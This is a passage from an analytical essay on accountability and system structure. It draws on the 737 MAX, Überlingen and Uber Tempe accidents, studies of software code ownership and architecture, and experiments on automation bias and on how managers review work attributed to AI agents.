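The FAA was poorly placed to notice any of this. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept approval of the safety analyses most relevant to MCAS, but delegated that too in the last months before certification. The Boeing organisation that exercised the delegated powers had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers. Still, the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not blame delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise, and thought it need not compromise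 safety if the regulator stays engaged.

#### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised the problem and told them to use the cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain noted several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

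A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

Investigators soon identified MCAS as a major factor in the first accident, but this did not prevent a second. Boeing's first bulletin to pilots and the FAA's emergency directive a day later did not mention MCAS, although Boeing described it in a message to airlines on 10 November 2018. The 737 MAX stayed in service. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began to give false readings just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

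#### What the investigators concluded

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. Its members believed that the FAA would probably have demanded a separate paper on this new use of the stabiliser if its specialists had known the details, and that closer involvement would probably have led to a safer design. These judgements are informed opinion, since nobody can rerun the certification. The team worked for only about five months, relied on preliminary accident reports and did not have to reach a consensus on its recommendations.

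The House committee's staff went further and accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Boeing's lawyers replied that its employees had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and described it as new. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff conceded that it was hard to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive pilots or had judged badly. The technical diagnosis is better established. FAA (2022), the regulator's own summary of its review, lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser first among the safety issues.

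#### Who answered for it

Boeing had to explain itself to Congress, prosecutors and the courts. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified before the House committee in October 2019 and lost his job two months later. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. It later accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in Ethiopia. Prosecutors concluded in 2024 that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. They then reached a new agreement with the company, and in November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case at their request.

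US prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had been unable to establish whether he knew about the redesign when he wrote to the FAA about three hours after the redesign was approved. The company was answerable even though this question remained open, but a case against one employee depended much more on who had known what that morning. A smaller firm, the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, lost its FAA certificate.

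### Überlingen

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart, and if that fails, a device called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) gives the pilots spoken commands. The TCAS units on two converging aircraft exchange signals, so one crew hears a command to climb and the other a command to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of what it is told.

In 2002 it was unclear what a crew should do if the controller's instructions conflicted with those from TCAS. International procedures barred controllers from redirecting an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but left the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot. The operating manual for the Tupolev Tu-154, a Russian airliner, treated the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an addition. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control.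 Many Western crews, however, had learned to follow TCAS.

A serious warning had already come on 31 January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS commanded that aircraft to climb, but its captain followed the controller, while the other crew obeyed their own TCAS command to descend. The pilots saw each other in time and passed about 135 metres apart, but the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japan's investigators called for a rule that pilots should always follow TCAS over a controller, but they did not publish their report until 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen.

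The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that part of German airspace. One of the two controllers on duty at its Zurich centre that night had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other, Peter Nielsen, had to cover two workstations and was busy with a delayed flight to another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw two aircraft converging but could not reach him by phone. This was a common-cause failure, because a single period of maintenance had removed several safeguards.

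A Tu-154 carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet. Nielsen noticed the conflict 43 seconds before impact and told the Tu-154 to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tu-154's copilot pointed out the command to climb, but an instructor in the cockpit replied that the controller was guiding them down. Nielsen, who had no display of TCAS commands, then repeated his instruction. The 757's crew followed their TCAS command, so both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board died.

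Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and the Tu-154's crew flew against the TCAS command. It found underlying causes in the rules on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, and in Skyguide's staffing, which had allowed controllers to work alone at night.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller tells them to do something else. TCAS takes precedence because it receives fresh data about once a second and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller works from a slower radar picture and can speak to only one crew at a time. Überlingen therefore strongly supports the idea that designers should settle in advance who or what prevails. Having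 a rule was not enough, however, since one crew had been following the order of precedence in its own manual. Both crews needed the same rule, and it had to favour the source with the better information.

Individuals faced very uneven consequences. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision went to Nielsen's home and killed him. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. It gave three of those convicted suspended prison terms and fined the fourth. In a separate case in 2006, a German court held that Germany was liable because it had never validly transferred control of the airspace to the Swiss company. The division of responsibility between the two countries had been unclear for years, but no court examined it until after the collision.

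### Uber's test car in Tempe

A collision in Tempe on 18 March 2018 is a harder case for the claim, because the test car had a simple line of authority. Uber's automated driving system controlled a modified Volvo, and a human operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over if necessary. Company policy forbade her to use a phone. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, partly to prevent the two from interfering with each other.

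That decision avoided the kind of conflict that occurred over Überlingen but also removed a safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with its braking system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

In practice the operator had little support. Uber put two people in each car until October 2017 and one after that. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. On the night of the accident, the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on her phone. Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road with a bicycle, away from any pedestrian crossing.

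The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | The laser sensor (lidar) also detects her, and the system now treats her as a stationary object of unknown type |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
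| 2.6 seconds | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | The system treats her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | She is fully in the car's path, it is too late to steer around her, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the system starts a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
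| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, which was early enough for the car to stop. At about 44 mph, it needed roughly 28 metres under hard braking. But whenever the system reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions when predicting where she would go. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. So for most of the five seconds between detection and impact, the system had no useful prediction that she would walk into the car's path.

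Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the system's frequent false alarms from making the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the system checked the hazard and left the operator a chance to act, but it did not warn her. After the delay, the system would still not brake at full force if that could no longer prevent the collision. After the accident, Uber removed the delay and arranged for Volvo's braking to stay on.

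The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about people's known tendency to stop monitoring automated systems. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture, and also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The governor of Arizona suspended Uber's testing in the state, and the company soon settled with members of Herzberg's family. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Only Vasquez was prosecuted. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

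Using the car's records, investigators traced the failure to specific design decisions and specific glances at a phone, to within a fraction of a second. The records did not prevent Herzberg's death, and a complete account of Uber's part in it led to no criminal charge against the company.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term *moral crumple zone* compares the operator who takes the blame to the part of a car that protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

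Vasquez partly fits the metaphor. She chose to watch her phone, and a person who was looking at the road might well have saved Herzberg, so she was not just a scapegoat. But the NTSB also held Uber's decisions partly responsible, and prosecutors charged only her. The evidence from other accidents is mixed. After the 737 MAX crashes, some commentators blamed poorly trained foreign pilots, although both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s and nobody had told them how MCAS worked. Boeing eventually bore most of the consequences. After the Überlingen collision, the court convicted managers as well as staff closer to the work, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the metaphor.

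In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) use the similar term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for AI outputs that she did not create and may not understand. They propose mapping everyone's duties before an accident, including those of engineers and managers, so that the person closest to it does not appear to be the only one with duties. They adapt a checklist from earlier work for finding duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. The checklist fits two of these accidents quite well. Authority over the Tu-154 was duplicated, and Boeing did not communicate the new powers of MCAS to the people who had to approve it or cope with it.

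The checklist would have revealed far fewer problems with Vasquez's duty, which was assigned to her alone and which she knew about. Porter and colleagues suggest a better test, which is whether people can practically carry out a duty with the support they have. They call it unrealistic, for example, to expect a human to take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle. In Tempe, the alarm left Vasquez a fifth of a second, so her only realistic chance of responding in time was to have been watching already, through hours of driving in which the car rarely needed her. Uber could see that the task was clear without checking whether people could do it. Lawmakers can also shift the burden, as the UK has done by giving people who ride in approved self-driving cars immunity for how the car drives.

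### The limits of accident reports

Investigators study systems that have failed, so their reports provide little evidence of how often the same structure works. The FAA delegated approvals to manufacturers throughout a period when, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, there was only one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The 737 MAX was approved under this system, but so were many safe aircraft. Without a comparison group, nobody can estimate from these reports how much a clearer structure would reduce the risk.

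Hindsight also makes structure look clearer than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. House investigators found the December 2015 question about a single sensor among an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. It looks like an obvious warning now, but the people who read it at the time were also reading many other questions about parts that never failed. An investigator who draws the lines of authority after a crash naturally starts from the component that caused it, but the designers did not know which component that would be.

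Near misses help somewhat with both problems, because they record what happened when a weak structure did not lead to deaths. The flight from Denpasar had the same sensor fault as the one that crashed the next day, and the Japanese aircraft faced the same contradiction as those over Überlingen. But the architecture was much the same within each pair, and the flights that survived had an extra pilot in the cockpit or the chance to see the other aircraft in time. These comparisons show how much luck can matter, but they can't isolate the effect of structure.

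The two versions of MCAS are the closest thing to a comparison of system structures. The tanker's version used more than one sensor and had tighter limits on its authority than the airliner's, and no tanker had crashed as the two airliners did. But there were far fewer tankers, and they had military crews and flew different missions, so they would probably have avoided such crashes even if the safer design had made no difference.

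## Statistical studies of large software projects

Unlike accident investigators, researchers who study a large software product can compare the parts that failed with the parts that didn't. Windows, for example, consists of thousands of compiled files called binaries, which Microsoft builds in much the same way. The company records who edited the code behind each binary, how often, and how many failures followed. If clear structure prevents faults, binaries with clearer structure should have fewer faults.

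### Conway's law and Windows Vista

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that an organisation can only design systems that copy its own communication structure. According to this idea, known as Conway's law, three teams that rarely talk will write a program in three parts, even if the problem divides more naturally into two. A company that wants to divide its software better may therefore have to reorganise its teams.

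In 2012 Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin tested Conway's law on pairs of programs that did similar jobs, one written by a close-knit organisation and the other by a loose open-source community. In every pair the community's program was more modular. This fits Conway's law, but a program's structure could also shape the organisation that writes it, because volunteers who hardly know each other can only work on a program that already divides into separate parts.

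*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examines whether the structure of the organisation that develops a binary predicts the binary's failures. The study covers 3,404 Windows Vista binaries, with more than 50 million lines of code, and counts failures in the first six months after release. The paper illustrates its eight measures with an invented company of 100 people in three divisions, whose engineers have edited a binary 250 times.

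| Measure | Value in the example | Expected sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who edited the binary and still work there | 32 | High |
| Engineers who edited it and have left | 0 | High |
| Number of edits | 250 | High |
| Level of the lowest manager whose staff made over 75% of the edits (the "owner") | Two levels below the division heads | Near the top |
| Owner's staff as a share of the division | 7 of 30 | High |
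| Share of edits from the owner's division | 200 of 250 | Low |
| Share of the editing engineers who report to the owner | 5 of 32 | Low |
| Divisions that each made over 10% of the edits | 2 | High |

The owner's level is the measure closest to a line of authority. In the example, one manager's staff made 190 of the 250 edits, or 76%, so that manager counts as the owner. But the researchers inferred ownership from edits and didn't check who had the formal right to approve a change or who would have to explain a failure.

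They combined the measures using logistic regression, which multiplies each measure by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score *s*. The formula *e<sup>s</sup>* / (1 + *e<sup>s</sup>*) turns the score into a probability, and the model flagged any binary above 50% as failure-prone. They fitted the weights on a random two thirds of the binaries, tested them on the remaining third, and repeated this 50 times.

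*Precision* is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and *recall* is the share of failure-prone binaries that were flagged. In the main comparison, the organisational model had a precision of 86.2% and a recall of 84.0%. So if 100 binaries were failure-prone, it would flag 84 of them and wrongly flag about 13 others. A model based on the history of edits to the code had a precision of 78.6% and a recall of 79.9%. One based on test coverage was nearly as precise as the organisational model, at 83.8%, but its recall was only 54.4%. Models based on code complexity, dependencies and earlier bugs also did worse.

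This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for clear organisation than it looks. Both the organisational model and the edit-history model include the number of edits, which is a poor measure of how a company is organised. The researchers also compared the models separately, so their results don't show how much the organisation chart adds once the size and complexity of a binary are known. This matters because a large binary naturally attracts more engineers from more divisions.

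*Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, another study of Vista, compared components built by teams in different places with those built by teams in one place and found a negligible difference in failures. The difference became even less significant after the researchers controlled for the number of developers, which suggests that the number of developers matters more than whether they work in the same place.

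### Code ownership

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined individual engineers' contributions to Windows Vista and Windows 7. It defined a binary's ownership as the share of changes made by its most active contributor. Anyone who made less than 5% of a binary's changes counted as a minor contributor. Thresholds between 2% and 10% gave similar results.

They measured the relationship with failures by Spearman correlation, which ranks the binaries on two measures and compares the rankings. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, −1 that it is reversed, and 0 that the rankings have no such relationship. Wilson (2011), in a review of the same title, reproduces the main results, of which these are the most relevant:

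| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Number of all contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Share of the top contributor | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

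The last column is hard to interpret because many Windows 7 binaries had no reported failures yet. In the other columns, binaries with many minor contributors had far more failures, and a relationship remained after Bird and colleagues controlled for other known influences on quality. They recommended that experienced engineers review minor contributors' changes with extra care.

The number of minor contributors, however, predicts failures hardly any better than the total number of contributors. The top contributor's share of contributions is a better measure of whether somebody is clearly in charge, but it is much more weakly related to failures. These figures are therefore better evidence that software with more contributors has more failures than that having a clear owner prevents them.

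In an earlier report, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, the same team (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) had found a relationship between ownership and quality in Vista, the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser, although its strength varied. In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014) then tested seven open-source Java systems, including three parts of Eclipse. They measured ownership for single files and for packages (groups of related files), and counted only faults found after release.

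Foucault and colleagues found much weaker results. Even in the best setting, fewer than half of the systems had a correlation above 0.5 between ownership and faults, and size and complexity were usually better predictors. In one system, Equinox, packages whose top contributor made a larger share of the changes had more faults when the researchers counted changes since the last release (0.60), but fewer when they counted the whole history (−0.49). The researchers suspect that open-source projects differ because a few "heroes" do most of the work while many other people fix one bug and leave, so the quality of the software may depend mainly on the heroes.

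Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, returned to Microsoft to study Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They measured ownership of files and directories because a manager can't easily split a binary so that one person owns it. For files, they counted anyone with less than half of the changes as a minor contributor. Foucault and colleagues had kept the 5% threshold, which hardly works for a single file because nobody's share can be as low as 5% until the file has had 20 changes. In two of the seven systems Foucault and colleagues studied, no file seems to have had a minor contributor since the last release.

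Greiler and colleagues found that files with more minor contributors had more bug fixes in every product, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.50. Files without a strong owner had six times as many bugs on average as those with one. For directories, the correlation between the percentage of minor contributors and the number of bugs was between 0.51 and 0.69.

The two replications' results are closer than their conclusions. Foucault and colleagues found file-level correlations of 0.17 to 0.45 for minor contributors over the whole history of a project, which overlaps with the range at Microsoft. They treated anything below 0.5 as too weak, while Greiler and colleagues used a convention that counts about 0.3 as a medium effect.

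The more serious disagreement is about size. Foucault and colleagues compared modules of similar size, but Greiler and colleagues did not adjust for file length. They did test whether ownership was only a proxy for frequent editing, by building a second model that used only the number of edits. That model did far worse, with a precision of 19%. But the test is not very reassuring, for two reasons. The precision was exactly 19% for every product, for both files and directories, which is odd for such different data, and a model based on edit history in the Vista study had a precision of nearly 79%.

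Greiler and colleagues' strongest results, for directories, have a further weakness. An engineer who makes the only change to a directory automatically owns all of it, and code changed only once has had little opportunity to collect bug fixes. They repeated the file analysis without files that had changed only once and got similar results, but they had no easy way to do the same for directories.

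### A file's place in the network

Another group of studies counts the links between files, which are closer to what engineers mean by architecture than the counts of people in the ownership studies. One file depends directly on another if it uses that file's code or data, and indirectly if it does so through a chain of other files. Changing a file may break any file that depends on it.

Suppose the infusion pump's software has five files. The screen file uses the dosing file. The dosing file and the schedule file use each other. The schedule file and a file that prints labels both use a file that converts units.

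| File | Files it depends on, directly or indirectly | Files that depend on it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 3 | 0 | Control |
| Dosing | 2 | 2 | Core |
| Schedule | 2 | 2 | Core |
| Units | 0 | 4 | Utility |
| Labels | 1 | 0 | Periphery |

If a programmer changes the units file and checks only direct dependencies, she will test the schedule and the labels but miss the dosing file and the screen, which the change can also break. The dosing and schedule files form a loop, so she can't fully test either one without the other.

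*Hidden Structure*, by Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, describes a method for tracing all the direct and indirect links in a real program. Daniel Sturtevant used related measures in his MIT thesis, *System design and the cost of architectural complexity* (2013). He found that, in the setting he studied, differences in architectural complexity could account for a threefold increase in defect density and a 50% drop in productivity. According to DX's *The Cost of Architectural Complexity*, a summary in a company newsletter, utility files had 48% more defects than peripheral files, control files had 2.4 times as many, and core files had 3.4 times as many. By comparison, files with highly complex internal code had 2.1 times as many bug fixes as files with simple code.

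Utility files had far fewer defects than core files, although many other files may depend on both, possibly because a programmer can test a utility file by itself. But the number of defects does not measure how far the effects of each one spread. A single fault in the units file could affect everything else on the pump, as the wrong entry in the shared drug table did.

The way researchers count defects may also exaggerate the effect of coupling. The title of MacCormack and Sturtevant (2016), *Technical debt and system architecture*, refers to "defect-related activity", which means work on defects rather than the defects themselves. If repairing the schedule file forces a programmer to edit the dosing file too, both files appear in the bug fix, although only one was wrong. Foucault and colleagues used data that linked every file in such a fix to the fault, and Greiler and colleagues acknowledge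 a similar problem in their own data.

Studies of other software have produced less consistent results. Hansen, Jónasson and Neukirchen (2009) calculated three measures of architecture, including coupling, for 1,141 open-source Java projects and found several significant relationships with defects or downloads. In a sample that large, however, even a correlation of about 0.06 is statistically significant. *The Relationship between Evolutionary Coupling and Defects in Large Industrial Software* (2017) examined files that tend to change together. Such coupling was less likely to be associated with defects in parts of the software that had fewer files and developers, and the relationship varied with the type of defect.

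### Size, difficulty and cause

File size alone can produce all of these patterns, even if structure has no effect on faults. Suppose a program has 100 small files, of which 10% are faulty, and 100 large files, of which 30% are faulty. Ownership has no effect on faults, but more people work on large files, so 70 of the large files and only 10 of the small ones lack a strong owner. Among the 80 files without a strong owner, 22 are faulty, or about 28%. Among the 120 with one, 18 are faulty, or 15%. Assigning strong owners to those 80 files would not change their fault rate, though a manager who looked only at these totals would expect it to fall by nearly half.

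Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing components of similar size. When Foucault and colleagues did so, the correlation for minor contributors to packages since the last release fell from 0.77 to 0.47 in Eclipse's Java tools and from 0.67 to 0.39 in the program Ant. In Log4J it fell from 0.59 to 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant. A weak to moderate relationship remains in some systems, and many of the tests on packages had too little data to detect one, so their conclusion that no relationship remains between modules of similar size is too strong.

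Controlling for code size can also remove part of a real effect. If code grows bloated because nobody is in charge of it, its size is one way poor ownership causes faults.

The difficulty of a module's task is harder to control for. A module that has to work with hundreds of kinds of printer may need many specialists and still have many faults, however clearly the company assigns responsibility for it. Faults can also increase the number of engineers who work on a file, because someone has to repair them. Greiler and colleagues dealt with this fairly well by leaving bug fixes out of their ownership measures, and including them made no significant difference.

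None of these researchers changed the structure of a project to see what would happen. Bird and colleagues' phrase "removal of low-expertise contributions" sounds like such an experiment, but they removed the contributions only from the data behind a fault-prediction model, which became much less accurate. Greiler and colleagues took this to mean that removing such contributions can improve the software. The result shows that data on minor contributors helps predict where the faults are. It doesn't show that Windows would have had fewer faults without those contributors, since somebody else would have had to make the same changes.

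### From fewer defects to accountability

These studies measure only how well teams prevented failures, and only roughly, because most of them count a misspelt menu and a lost file as one defect each. The researchers didn't record whether anyone had to explain a failure to a customer, a regulator or a court.

A version-control system records who made each change, so a company can often find the person who introduced a fault. But that person may not be able to explain the design. Nagappan and colleagues found that an average of 31 engineers worked on each Vista binary that came from an earlier version of Windows. Only two of the 31 had contributed code to the same binary in Windows Server 2003.

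The best evidence on responsibility comes from Greiler and colleagues' interviews with six members of the Office team. Office discouraged strong ownership, and its engineers worked on many different files, but an expert in the area always had to know about a change and approve it. The engineers were worried about files that several people had unexpectedly been changing at once, but not about files they expected several people to edit. The expected sharing is collective ownership, in which a group shares clear responsibilities. The unexpected sharing may be non-ownership, in which hardly anyone is accountable for quality, but it can look the same as collective ownership in a count of edits.

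Greiler and colleagues advise against imposing strong ownership everywhere, partly because it stops knowledge from spreading. Where accountability is unclear, they recommend an owner who knows about every change but doesn't have to make them all. That seems sensible, but six people in one product group are weak evidence for it.

AI-written code makes edit counts even harder to interpret, because all of these measures assume that whoever changes a file often knows it well. If an AI agent makes 90 of the 100 changes to a file, the agent is a very strong owner by Bird's definition, but it cannot be held accountable. If the company credits those changes to the engineer who started the agent, she becomes the strong owner of code she may never have read. A record of who reviewed and approved each change, as in Office, would be a better guide to who can explain the code, provided the reviewers actually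 read it.

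## Experiments with people who supervise automated systems

Many companies rely on human reviewers to catch an AI agent's mistakes. The claim that transparent architecture makes AI behaviour more accountable implies that these reviewers will be more careful if the decision is explicitly theirs. Psychologists can test this directly by giving many people the same task and changing only what they must answer for or what they can see.

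### Over-reliance on automation

People who have an automated aid tend to stop checking for problems themselves, which psychologists call *automation bias*. It leads to *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows the aid's bad advice without checking it or despite better information that contradicts it.

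In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

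Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Still, they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, while the unaided students got 84 right. The aid raised average performance but made people much worse at catching its mistakes, and catching those mistakes is the main reason to have a supervisor.

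Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that pairs of students missed events the automated system failed to announce (omission errors) and followed its wrong instructions (commission errors) about as often as individuals did. Training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

### What supervisors must answer for

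Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar flight task to test whether accountability helps. They told most of the students that they would have to justify one of four things: their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed, or how well they followed the target. The rest did not have to justify anything. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds, but those accountable for speed or for following the target did not.

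A duty can be explicit and still cover the wrong thing. If a company tells a reviewer to clear 50 of an AI agent's invoices an hour, her responsibility is clear, but it is closer to the one that didn't help.

Accountability also helped in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 students had to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task. Some had an aid that was right 80% of the time, and others had one that was right 60% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

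The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew with highly automated cockpits, and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps professional pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing. That can't be true of everyone who supervises a machine, since the safety driver in Tempe was looking at her phone despite an explicit duty to watch the road.

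The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that accountability sometimes improves judgement, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes it worse. It is most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thought if people know about it before they form an opinion, and if the audience they will answer to meets five conditions:

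- They do not know the audience's own views, so they can't just tell it what it wants to hear.
- The audience cares about accuracy.
- It is more interested in how they reached a decision than in the result.
- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

Accountability to the wrong audience can do harm. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability led some of them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, which was not always the most accurate information. In a review of accountability research, Hall (2015) lists other bad effects, including more age stereotyping and wasted resources.

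Lerner and Tetlock's five conditions all describe the forum, which architecture diagrams usually leave out. Suppose a reviewer's boss has publicly promised that the company's new AI agent will succeed. The reviewer knows what her boss wants to hear, so answering to him may not make her more critical of the agent. And if she learns that she was the agent's official supervisor only when something goes wrong, she finds out too late for it to have affected her judgement.

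### AI agents on the organisation chart

An organisation chart makes lines of authority explicit, and some companies now list AI agents on theirs. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles of Boston University, with Hsu and other colleagues at the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The researchers then tested whether managers check a document less carefully if they think an "AI employee" wrote it.

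About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained planted errors. The HR managers reviewed job descriptions and the finance managers reviewed budgets. Within each field, everyone received the same documents, and only the stated origin differed. The researchers told one group that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. They told another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. They told the rest that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

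The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It equals twice the number of real errors a manager found, divided by the sum of the passages she flagged and the errors in the documents. If the documents contained 20 errors and she flagged 12 passages, 8 of which were real errors, her score would be 16 ÷ 32, or 0.5. Managers in the AI tool group scored 0.48 on average.

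Managers could also ask for another person to review the documents. Asking earned them a bonus if they had found fewer than half of the errors, but cost them money if they had found most. Finally, they divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

Across all 813 managers, attributing the drafts to an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Effects appeared only among managers whose employers already had AI agents on their organisation charts. The table shows how the results changed with the AI employee label, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

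| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Asked for further review, at a possible cost | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility assigned to the manager | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

In the last column, accuracy fell by 16%, from 44 points to about 37. Managers in this subgroup did not show the same pattern when they thought a human employee had written the drafts. They were, if anything, slightly more accurate, and less likely to ask for further review. Wiles and colleagues infer that managers delegate to an AI employee as they would to a person but do not check its work as they would a person's.

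Wiles explained the idea in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, an article in the trade magazine HCAMag. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet usually blame themselves, she said, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think that Steve had made the mistake.

#### How strong the subgroup result is

A result from a subgroup is weaker evidence than one from the whole sample, partly because it rests on fewer people. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts, the subgroup contained about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each label. The AI employee label reduced accuracy by 8.4 points more in this subgroup than among the other managers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1 point to about 16, so the true difference could be negligible or large.

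The draft's tables compare the two kinds of organisation on 24 outcomes. Even if the label had the same effect in both, about one of these comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance. Four passed, but they overlap because they all depend on how many errors managers found or whether they asked for help. The shifts in responsibility passed only a looser 10% threshold.

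Researchers can guard against this problem by announcing their comparisons in advance. The trial's public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), says the researchers balanced the groups by the manager's field, how often she reviews other people's work and how often she uses AI, but it does not list the organisation chart among these characteristics. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers planned from the start to analyse these managers separately.

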